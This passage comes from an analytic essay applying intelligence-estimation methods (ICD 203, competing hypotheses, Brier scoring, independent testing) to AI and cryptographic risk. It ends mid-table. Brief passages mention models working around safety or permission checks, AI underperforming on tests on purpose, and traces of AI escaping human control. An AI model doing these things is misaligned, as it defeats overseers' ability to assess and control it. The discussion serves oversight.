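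It is hard to say how large the underestimate was. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the programme's official papers remain classified and that most of what outsiders know comes from former civilian-side staff, who were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

### Did false alarms cause the misses?

People who have heard too many false alarms seem likely to ignore a true one, and the Cuban case looks like a good example. Before January 1962 the CIA had collected 211 reports of missiles or related activity on the island, and every one was false or mistaken. Some dated from before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons. Lehman writes that analysts had "naturally" come to treat such reports with great suspicion. In August 1962 their superiors told them not to publish anything about missile bases until specialists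 had checked it against aerial photographs.

The dates weaken this explanation. No sighting of the real missiles had reached Washington by 19 September, so the estimators had no true report to disbelieve. Analysts then used reports from agents and refugees to identify San Cristóbal as a suspected site by about 1 October. The checking rule may have caused some delay after that, because specialists could not confirm a report about an area that no aircraft had photographed recently. But the restrictions on flights seem to have mattered more.

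A false alarm may also have made people slower to accept that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). *The Yellow Rain Affair*, a later review of declassified evidence, found that the events could be explained without any chemical or biological weapons except riot-control agents. According to EBSCO's encyclopaedia article *Yellow Rain Hearing*, the affair damaged American credibility among scientists.

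Davis recalls that academics cast doubt on the claims about Southeast Asia and also on suspicions about a 1979 anthrax outbreak that began near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The suspicions about Sverdlovsk were well founded, so the bad accusation about Southeast Asia may have discredited them. But Davis was one of the officers being criticised. He does not say that any government rejected solid evidence for this reason, and there was little such evidence until Pasechnik arrived.

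The missile gap error cannot have caused the low forecasts of medium-range missiles, because the agencies made both mistakes at the same time, sometimes in the same document.

There is better evidence that missing a real threat can lead to a false alarm later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been larger and more advanced than American agencies had thought. It included electromagnetic separation, a way of enriching uranium that the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. The agencies relied partly on that experience when they overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Laurence Silberman of the WMD Commission blamed the overestimate on assumptions from the 1991 war and a lack of new information.

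### AI forecasts that were too low

Predictions about AI have also repeatedly been too low. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) gives several examples. MATH, a set of competition problems, was published with a prediction that existing methods would not bring AI to human level. With only minor changes to how models were trained and tested, scores soon rose far above the most aggressive forecasts in a prediction contest. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably earn an A on his exam before 2029, and three months later GPT-4 got one. A model clearly beat human experts on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, less than a year after its release.

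In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities of human extinction from AI. Their error about mathematics counts against any estimate that depended on slow progress, but it does not show that the extinction probabilities were too low.

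In 2026, even people who extrapolated from recent progress sometimes underestimated what AI could do. Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity.

A list of surprises, like a list of failed alarms, cannot show how often forecasters make that kind of mistake. Karnofsky also notes that researchers tend to design tests just beyond what current models can do, so we should expect rapid improvement on them. Forecasters have also overestimated what people can do with AI. They expected about five times as many novices to finish the laboratory trial's core tasks as actually did. Raising every AI forecast to allow for past surprises would have made that one less accurate.

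### When a small probability is enough

Whether to act on a threat depends on more than how likely it is. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss *L*, that it has a probability *p*, and that a protective measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the loss. On average the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth taking if that is more than it costs, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

For a measure that costs $1 billion and removes 10 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is:

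1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1 per cent

The measure saves an average of $0.2 billion if the probability is 0.2 per cent, which is less than it costs, but $2 billion if the probability is 2 per cent, which is well above its cost. Raising the estimate from the first figure to the second therefore reverses the decision, although many readers would call both probabilities "very unlikely".

On the same numbers, if the true probability is 0.2 per cent and the government acts because someone told it 2 per cent, it loses $0.8 billion on average. If the true probability is 2 per cent and it does nothing because someone told it 0.2 per cent, it loses $1 billion on average. These losses are similar, but the difference grows when the true probability is higher. A false alarm can never waste more than the $1 billion that the measure costs, while ignoring a threat with a true probability of 20 per cent loses an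 average of $19 billion.

This is the best argument for leaning towards overestimates, but it assumes that the measure is harmless. Some measures add danger of their own. A country that starts a crash programme to overtake a rival in AI may skip safety tests, and one that rushes to build missiles may have more accidents with them. Let *d* be the chance that the measure itself causes a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. Ignoring the tiny chance that both happen, the threshold becomes:

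*p* > (*C* + *dL*) / (*rL*)

If *d* is only half a per cent, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. A government that takes the measure when the true probability is 0.2 per cent loses $5.8 billion on average instead of $0.8 billion. If *d* is 10 per cent, the measure is not worth taking even if disaster is certain.

American estimators in the Cold War left out *d* because they hardly considered how Moscow might react to American weapons. Garthoff adds that limited evidence suggests Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated how warlike the West was. Each side could then mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

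### Is it prudent to overestimate?

People who would rather overestimate a threat than underestimate it usually point to the size of the possible loss. This argument is stronger for AI because some of the feared outcomes are permanent. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that humanity could not learn from a catastrophe it did not survive, and that this leads some researchers to prioritize preventing very bad outcomes even when they are improbable. Chorev and Predd add that some precautions that now seem unnecessary will look obvious in hindsight. That is true of precautions against disasters that happen, but others will still seem unnecessary.

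Kent thought that worst-case estimates mainly protected the people who wrote them, because an analyst who had warned of everything could not be accused of complacency. He expected readers to tire of the "cry of wolf", or else to be frightened into paralysis or "a drastically wrong policy decision". The evidence that false alarms make people ignore true ones is thin, as the Cuban dates show. There is much more evidence that false alarms lead to bad decisions. In 2003, for example, the United States and its allies went to war largely over weapons that Iraq did not have.

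Sometimes leaders have avoided the damage inflated warnings can cause only by discounting them. In December 1950, American intelligence agencies wrote that they could not disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided on a general war. A president who took that as a forecast would have had a reason to strike first. Garthoff credits American leaders with refusing to assume that war was inevitable.

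An overestimate can also direct attention to the wrong danger. In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned of a critical 24 months in which the Soviet Union might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and retreat. Garthoff traces the crisis that came, over Cuba, to Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America from home, so it had a reason to move shorter-range ones closer. Similarly, money spent on defending American cities against nonexistent heavy bombers did not protect bases in Europe, which faced twice as many medium bombers as the agencies had forecast.

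Supporters of high estimates can fairly reply that all these costs belong in *C* and *d*, and that a threat to everyone's survival may still outweigh them. It often will when the precaution is cheap and harmless. This justifies acting on a low probability, but it doesn't justify reporting a higher one. The rule already multiplies the probability by the loss, so an analyst who raises the probability because the loss would be terrible counts the loss twice.

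Officials at the White House meeting of September 1962 could have applied the rule without any new evidence. Even if they thought missiles in Cuba were unlikely, they could have concluded that one more flight over the west of the island was worth the risk to a pilot and the diplomatic trouble. They only had to discuss the small probability openly and weigh it against the harm a surprise might do.

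Inflating the figure would also do harm when the decision to act is right. Suppose an analyst believes that the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 2 per cent but reports 20 per cent to make sure that the government buys the $1 billion measure. An official then proposes a different measure that costs $15 billion and also removes a tenth of the loss. This measure is worth buying only if the chance of the disaster is above 15 per cent, so the reported figure appears to justify it, although it would save only $2 billion on average. Reporting 2 per cent would have justified the $1 billion measure and ruled out the $15 billion one.

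## Rules for making estimates, and the evidence that they work

An honest estimate of 2 per cent is of little use if readers can't tell what it is based on or how often its authors are right. Congress tried to fix this for American intelligence in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. It required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to ensure that their reports met proper standards of analysis. ODNI set out the standards in a 2007 directive, ICD 203, and ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director approved new versions in 2015 and 2023.

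### What analysts have to tell the reader

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe whatever affects a source's credibility, such as its access, its motives and whether anyone has vetted it. Had this rule been followed in the Iraq estimate, readers would have learned that no American officer had questioned Curveball. Labelling a doubtful source is safer than discarding it. Like any defector, Vladimir Pasechnik had a reason to please his hosts, but the Soviet biological weapons programme he revealed in 1989 was real. A service that ignored all defectors would have fewer false alarms but would miss real programmes.

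Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong. This rule applies to both overestimates and underestimates of a threat. The bomber forecasts depended on a second Soviet factory that nobody had seen, and analysts failed to expect missiles in Cuba because they held an untested belief that Soviet leaders understood how the United States would react.

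ICD 203 requires intelligence reports to cover plausible alternatives, especially unlikely events with severe effects, and to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Recorded dissent can expose both overestimates and underestimates of a threat, but only if readers see it. The agencies recorded their dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, but officials left it out of their speeches. ICD 203 doesn't apply to politicians who quote the agencies.

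To express a probability in words, analysts must choose from a fixed scale:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Confidence describes how good the evidence is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in an estimate that a rumour has a 50 per cent chance of being true.

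A scale like this might have helped in September 1962. By today's definition, an "unlikely" Soviet deployment in Cuba would have had a 20 to 45 per cent chance, enough to justify another flight over the island. But the scale is too coarse for catastrophes, where the difference between 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent can decide whether a precaution is worth taking. ODNI calls a 2 per cent chance "remote" and has no term for 0.2 per cent, so analysts should give the number for risks this small.

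It isn't clear how much analysts use the scale. One contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says only a tiny percentage used it. Analysts often write "likely" or "unlikely", but without checking the word against a table.

Some agencies also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. Israeli military intelligence created such a post to guard against missed threats after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. An advocate objects to good estimates as well as bad ones, so an objection alone is no reason to change an estimate. The advocate helps by finding facts that others can check, such as the wall that blocked the path Curveball described.

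The choice of advocate matters too. Team B's sponsors picked people who already thought the estimates of Soviet power were too low, so the exercise was very unlikely to correct an overestimate. An agency worried about both overestimates and underestimates needs one person to argue that the danger is smaller than the draft estimate and another to argue that it is larger.

For a long time, people adopted these rules mainly because they sounded sensible. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, complain that intelligence services adopted most of their structured techniques with very little testing. The paper tests one of the best known, *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH).

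### A secret Chinese AI programme, step by step

In ACH, an analyst lists every plausible explanation and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. For example, an analyst assessing the claim that China has a secret state programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would consider at least three possibilities: a crash programme on the scale of the largest American projects, a small project hidden in existing data centres, or competing companies with no secret state project.

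The analyst puts the evidence in a table and rates each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). These ratings are illustrative:

| Evidence | Large programme | Small hidden project | No secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman told American officials he had "heard things" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads of Chinese companies say they want AGI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
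| Published national plans hardly mention AGI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The state has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **0** | **0** |

The top three rows fit every hypothesis equally well. Rumours circulate whether or not they are true, companies can want AGI without state support, and a shortage of chips could mean either that a secret programme has taken them or that American export controls are working. The analyst therefore removes these rows, even though people constantly cite such evidence in arguments about China. Only the lack of centralised computing counts strongly against any of the hypotheses.

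The analyst next asks what would change the result. Here the result depends on a single row. If Beijing could gather hundreds of thousands of chips without anyone noticing, the −2 should be a 0 and all three hypotheses would have equal scores. Finally, the analyst lists signs to watch for, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or a huge new power supply for a data centre with no known customer.

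The exercise gives a reason to doubt the large programme. It also keeps the small project on the list, which gives some protection against overlooking a real threat. American analysts would have benefited from a similar table on Iraq, since in 12 years they never wrote a paper on whether Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons.

But the scoring is seriously flawed because it counts only negative ratings, so a hypothesis that predicts nothing can't lose. The hypothesis of a small hidden project ties with the hypothesis of no project because such a project would leave few traces. Similarly, no test ruled out red mercury because it had no fixed properties. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that strongly fits four items of evidence and strongly contradicts one. Under ACH, it scores worse than a hypothesis that mildly contradicts one item and otherwise has almost nothing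 to do with the evidence.

ACH also has no step for how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose an analyst starts with 5 per cent for the large programme, 15 per cent for the small one and 80 per cent for none. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no centralised computing would be 10, 90 and 95 per cent respectively. Multiplying gives:

Large programme: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Small project: 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135

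No secret project: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760

Dividing each by their total of 0.9 gives about 0.6, 15 and 84 per cent. The small project and no project are no longer equally likely. Another analyst might start from different figures, but both analysts would have to write theirs down, and a critic could then say which figure is wrong.

### The experiment with fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to two groups of 25. One group had half a day's training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it on a test problem. The other group could use any method on the problem and was trained afterwards.

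The analysts had to estimate how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The researchers used these figures to calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

ACH did not make the analysts more accurate. Their answers were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 points for the analysts who did not use it. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it.

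ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart, but this didn't improve their probability estimates.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work and found a likely reason. Only three of the 25 analysts who used ACH took account of the size of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. Just five in the ACH group followed the instruction to count only contradictory evidence. Nine in the ACH group chose the right tribe, compared with eight in the other group.

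This was one small experiment, with perfectly reliable evidence and no one trying to deceive the analysts. ACH might do better on a messy problem where people tend to settle on an answer too early. Earlier studies offer little support for that. Dhami and colleagues found that these studies had very small samples and often lacked a proper comparison group. In one study of 24 people, ACH reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among those with some.

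Simple arithmetic worked better than the training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and much of that gain came from averaging just two or three people's answers. These improvements are less impressive than they look, because someone who knew nothing and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have been wrong by only 13.5 points. The analysts did know something, but most of them hid it by giving answers that were too certain.

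### Keeping score

Researchers usually judge forecasters by comparing many of their probabilities with what happened. The *Brier score* is the average of the squared differences, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose that an official gives ten statements a 90 per cent chance of being true, and six of them are true. The score is:

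[6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33

If the official had said 60 per cent each time, the score would have been 0.24. Almost all of the score in the first case comes from the four confident mistakes.

Real officials do about as badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time. Their average score was 0.28, and most would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything.

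Officials also leaned towards false alarms. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average estimates should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110 per cent, apparently because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. An agency that asks only "Is Iraq building a bomb?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one that also asks what else Iraq's aluminium tubes could be for.

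Friedman gave a random half of one set of participants a warning, which took about two minutes to read, about how overconfident earlier groups had been. The warned participants scored 0.274 on average and the others scored 0.291, where lower is better. The warning helped, but the warned group still did worse than people who said 50 per cent every time.

Professional analysts can do far better when they write about their own subject. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put the outcome on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their score was 0.074, where lower is better. Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.24.

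Some of these forecasts were fairly safe, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. The researchers also had to leave out forecasts that were too vague to judge or had no number. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent raised the score to only 0.097. A later study of 2,013 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found that the analysts did well, and that easy topics were not the main reason.

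The Canadians' main fault was *under*confidence. Mandel and Barnes improved the match between forecasts and outcomes by changing forecasts of 75 per cent to 90 and forecasts of 25 per cent to 10. The same adjustment would have made the estimates of Friedman's officials even worse. No single adjustment suits every forecaster, and an agency can find out which one it needs only by scoring its own forecasts. Friedman reports that American agencies have traditionally resisted such scoring because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

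Scoring estimates counts misses and false alarms alike, which could help agencies avoid swinging from one error to the other after each scandal. An agency might become too suspicious after missing an attack, then too cautious after invading troops find no weapons.

The largest experiments on improving forecasts came from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the work of the winning team, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in the first year, and over two years they forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

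The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to have about 45 minutes of training or none. Both training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the first week of a question, these teams scored about 0.13 (converted to the scale above), and untrained people working alone scored 0.23. In the last week, the elite teams scored about 0.04 and the untrained people working alone about 0.13.

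The superforecasters kept their lead in the second year, so it was not only luck. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of working in elite teams from the talent of the people in them. Training added little for people already in ordinary teams. In the second year, trained and untrained teams had the same score in the last week of a question.

### Why scores say little about a catastrophe

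The tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average. Checking a forecast of human extinction by 2100 is very different, and the Brier score is poorly suited to it.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.01 per cent, a hundredfold difference. In a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both almost perfect. In a year with one, their scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are also close.

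Accuracy on short-term questions has not so far shown whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, using the 38 of its 172 tournament questions from 2022 that had answers. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. Most individuals also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The group's median forecast did much better than the typical individual, which is another point in favour of averaging.

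The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. It would keep doing well until a real threat arrived. On AI progress, where there was change, superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

Forecasters can still be scored on the steps that come before the disaster in a threat model. For an attack with a pathogen, they could predict whether novices with AI in the next large trial will finish at least twice as many laboratory tasks as novices without it. For a loss of control, they could estimate how often monitoring will catch a company's new model working around permission checks in its first three months of use. Each question needs a date, a threshold and someone to decide the answer.

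The most useful steps to forecast are those on which worried and sceptical forecasters disagree. Suppose the worried forecaster gives a step a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 and the sceptic gives it 20 per cent. If it happens, the odds that the worried forecaster has the better account of that step triple (0.6 / 0.2). If it doesn't, the odds move twofold towards the sceptic (0.8 / 0.4). Scoring these forecasts makes it harder for either side to explain away every surprise, but neither result shows who is right about the whole chain, and nobody can score a route to disaster that no one has thought of.

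### What AI reports do already

AI companies have adopted some of these habits without calling them intelligence standards. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic recorded the disagreement among its chemistry experts and explained why it now rated the risk from misaligned models "low" rather than "very low". It also considered competing explanations for why a model had worked around safety checks.

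The words "low" and "very low" would fail ODNI's standard unless Anthropic attached numbers to them, because one reader may take them to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. Anthropic also made it harder to tell a finding from a precaution when it left its doubts about the model's help with weapons out of the summary. It could have treated the model as dangerous, to guard against missing a real threat, and still stated those doubts.

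Researchers outside the companies have begun to borrow directly from intelligence work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 traces that an AI system might leave if it escaped human control, and rates each for how easily outsiders could observe it and how much it would reveal. Activity that continues through the night gets a low rating because it is easy to mimic. Analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) likewise give less weight to evidence that fits more than one explanation.

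Bollinger and colleagues say they could not check their methods against real cases of lost control because none has been confirmed, and that public information alone cannot reveal such a case in real time or with high confidence. Yet in their summary they call detection from open sources a "viable pathway" to reducing catastrophic risks, but in the abstract only "partially feasible". They also rely on 14 interviews with anonymous experts. Anonymity may have made the experts more candid, but readers can't tell whether any of them sells monitoring tools or works for a company that would have to be monitored. The researchers could have disclosed each expert's interests without giving a name.

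Published, scored forecasts would be the most useful addition to reports like these. Google DeepMind already forecasts when its models will reach dangerous thresholds, so it can prepare safeguards in time. If it published each forecast with a date and a probability, outsiders could see within a year or two whether the company tends to expect dangerous abilities too early or too late.

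## Independent tests of AI claims, and policies that survive a wrong estimate

A developer that publishes forecasts about its own models still chooses which tests to run, which version to test and which results to release. Outsiders can correct for this only by running their own tests, and what they learn depends heavily on the developer's terms of access.

### What an outside test needs

Evaluators need access before release, because attackers may learn of a later warning at the same time as defenders. They also need to test the version customers will get. Much of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview came from people who had tested different versions of it.

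Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities need more access to a model than customers get. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse test works only if the evaluators are better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. Developers could give evaluators this advantage by providing a version without safety training, or by letting them train the model further on the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

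A test should resemble real use and include older models and ordinary tools for comparison, since a frightening result may be nothing new. Developers and evaluators should also publish the tests that found nothing. Suppose that a developer runs 20 independent tests, and that a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of looking dangerous on each of them by luck. The chance of at least one alarming result is:

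1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 per cent

A press release about that one result would be accurate and very misleading.

An evaluator's income should not depend on the developer whose models it tests. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, and could see most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The arrangement gave outsiders less reason to trust the scores, though it did not make them wrong.

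Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It is funded by the government, tested Mythos Preview before the public could buy a version, and compared the model with an older one. It also acknowledged that its undefended networks were unrealistic. But no British law requires developers to hand over their models, so a company that disliked AISI's findings could stop cooperating. Ministers may also prefer mild findings if they are courting AI companies, or alarming ones if they want new powers. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it also depends on them for early access.

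The law does little to guarantee that access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company can comply by reporting that none did. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and gives the European Commission power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI from August 2026.

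Independent access would have helped most with Curveball, because German intelligence would not let American officers question him. With AI, access would not solve every problem, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, for instance. Barnett and Thiergart explain that researchers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the model on examples of the task, but no examples exist of an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

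### The lattice papers, which outsiders could check

In November 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders unusually good conditions for checking an alarming result. An internal version of Claude had made discoveries about lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had based its ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards on it. Both are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one.

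Anthropic showed the results to several members of a new panel of cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later. One paper proves that a quantum computer could attack certain lattice problems in a new way. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

The company also published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers did not have to trust Anthropic's reasoning. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the paper, a job Anthropic gave to AI models. Someone also has to work out whether the theorem has any practical effect on people's bank accounts.

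The panel took on the last of these jobs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack on the NIST standards would need vastly more computation than the best existing attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the new attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, a number with 302 digits.

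An attack can be a real mathematical advance and still be useless, because it may be faster only on very large problems. The table compares two hypothetical attacks on a problem of size *n*. The old one takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. The new one takes 2 to the power of 16 × (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)², which grows much more slowly but is far larger for small problems.

| Problem size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
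|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> steps | 2<sup>1024</sup> steps |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>512</sup> steps | 2<sup>1600</sup> steps |
| 8,192 | 2<sup>4096</sup> steps | 2<sup>2704</sup> steps |

The new attack is faster only in the last row, and both NIST standards fix the corresponding size at 256. A headline that AI had found a "faster attack" on the standards would therefore be false for the systems people use.

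The panel also made good use of negative results. Anthropic had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems that use lattices without special structure. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It urged AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Effort matters, as coverage did in the search for Soviet missile sites, because a brief failed attack is only weak evidence of a system's strength.

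Others reached similar conclusions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change was more dangerous than the attack. On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, but did not explain how it reached that view.

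The process had weaknesses. Anthropic chose who saw the papers early, and a company that did this regularly could learn which experts were easiest to please. The two weeks of private review also gave rumours time to spread. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes false claims on social media that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. Publication ended that rumour. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, so its verdict will need updating.

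### A warning that outsiders could not check

Two days after the papers appeared, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the American agencies responsible for cyber policy, codes, and civilian cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the cryptography, but said after consulting the companies that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

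Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the lattice papers as the background to the NSA's advice. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery behind the warning concerned other algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. NIST's confidence in the lattice standards was therefore no reason to trust the encryption they are meant to replace.

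On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. The companies kept the methods and exact dates secret.

Two governments and two rival companies agree that the weaknesses are real, but they may not be four independent sources. The American agencies consulted the companies, and the NCSC heard about the discovery from its American partner. Separate discoveries by the two companies would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies found the same weakness or whether either knew about the other's work.

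The companies' plans are more persuasive. Both are moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Rebuilding a company's encryption in a hurry is expensive, whereas Khrushchev could boast about mass-producing missiles without spending anything. The companies' haste suggests they don't think the weaknesses are trivial, though they may also be worried about quantum computers or their reputations.

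With so little official information, people turned to hints, several of which Soghoian (2026) collects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were both affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone might have found an attack on common elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a system broken when an attack does better than its designers promised, even if the attack is impractical. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

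A company could prove that it has a secret attack, without describing it, by breaking a new key created by an independent cryptographer. Red mercury dealers never submitted to a test on a buyer's terms. But this kind of test would work only for an attack that someone can carry out in practice, and it would reveal to foreign codebreakers which system to study. Soghoian proposes that the government brief academic cryptographers and leave them free to speak. That would let more people judge the claim, though officials would still have to decide what the experts could say without helping an attacker.

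The government may be moving the other way. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the NSA's plans for sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026) reports that the agency has already told laboratories to stop. Soghoian, citing a Reuters report, adds that the proposed rules include security clearances for researchers and an NSA "first look" at findings.

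The agency has a good reason to keep attack methods from criminals and rival states. It also breaks other countries' codes, so it can gain when a weakness stays secret. Under such rules, the November papers might have stayed secret too, including the three that support the security of lattice systems. The public would hear about dangers but almost never about systems that had survived an attack.

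### Measures that suit several estimates

People who cannot check a warning can still choose precautions that make sense whether or not the warning is true. For encryption, CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Most traffic protected by ML-KEM already combines it with an older method.

The table shows why people with very different estimates might choose a hybrid. The figures are invented losses in billions of dollars, and they ignore the small chance that both methods fail.

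| | Neither method fails | Old method fails | New method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 0 | 100 | 0 |
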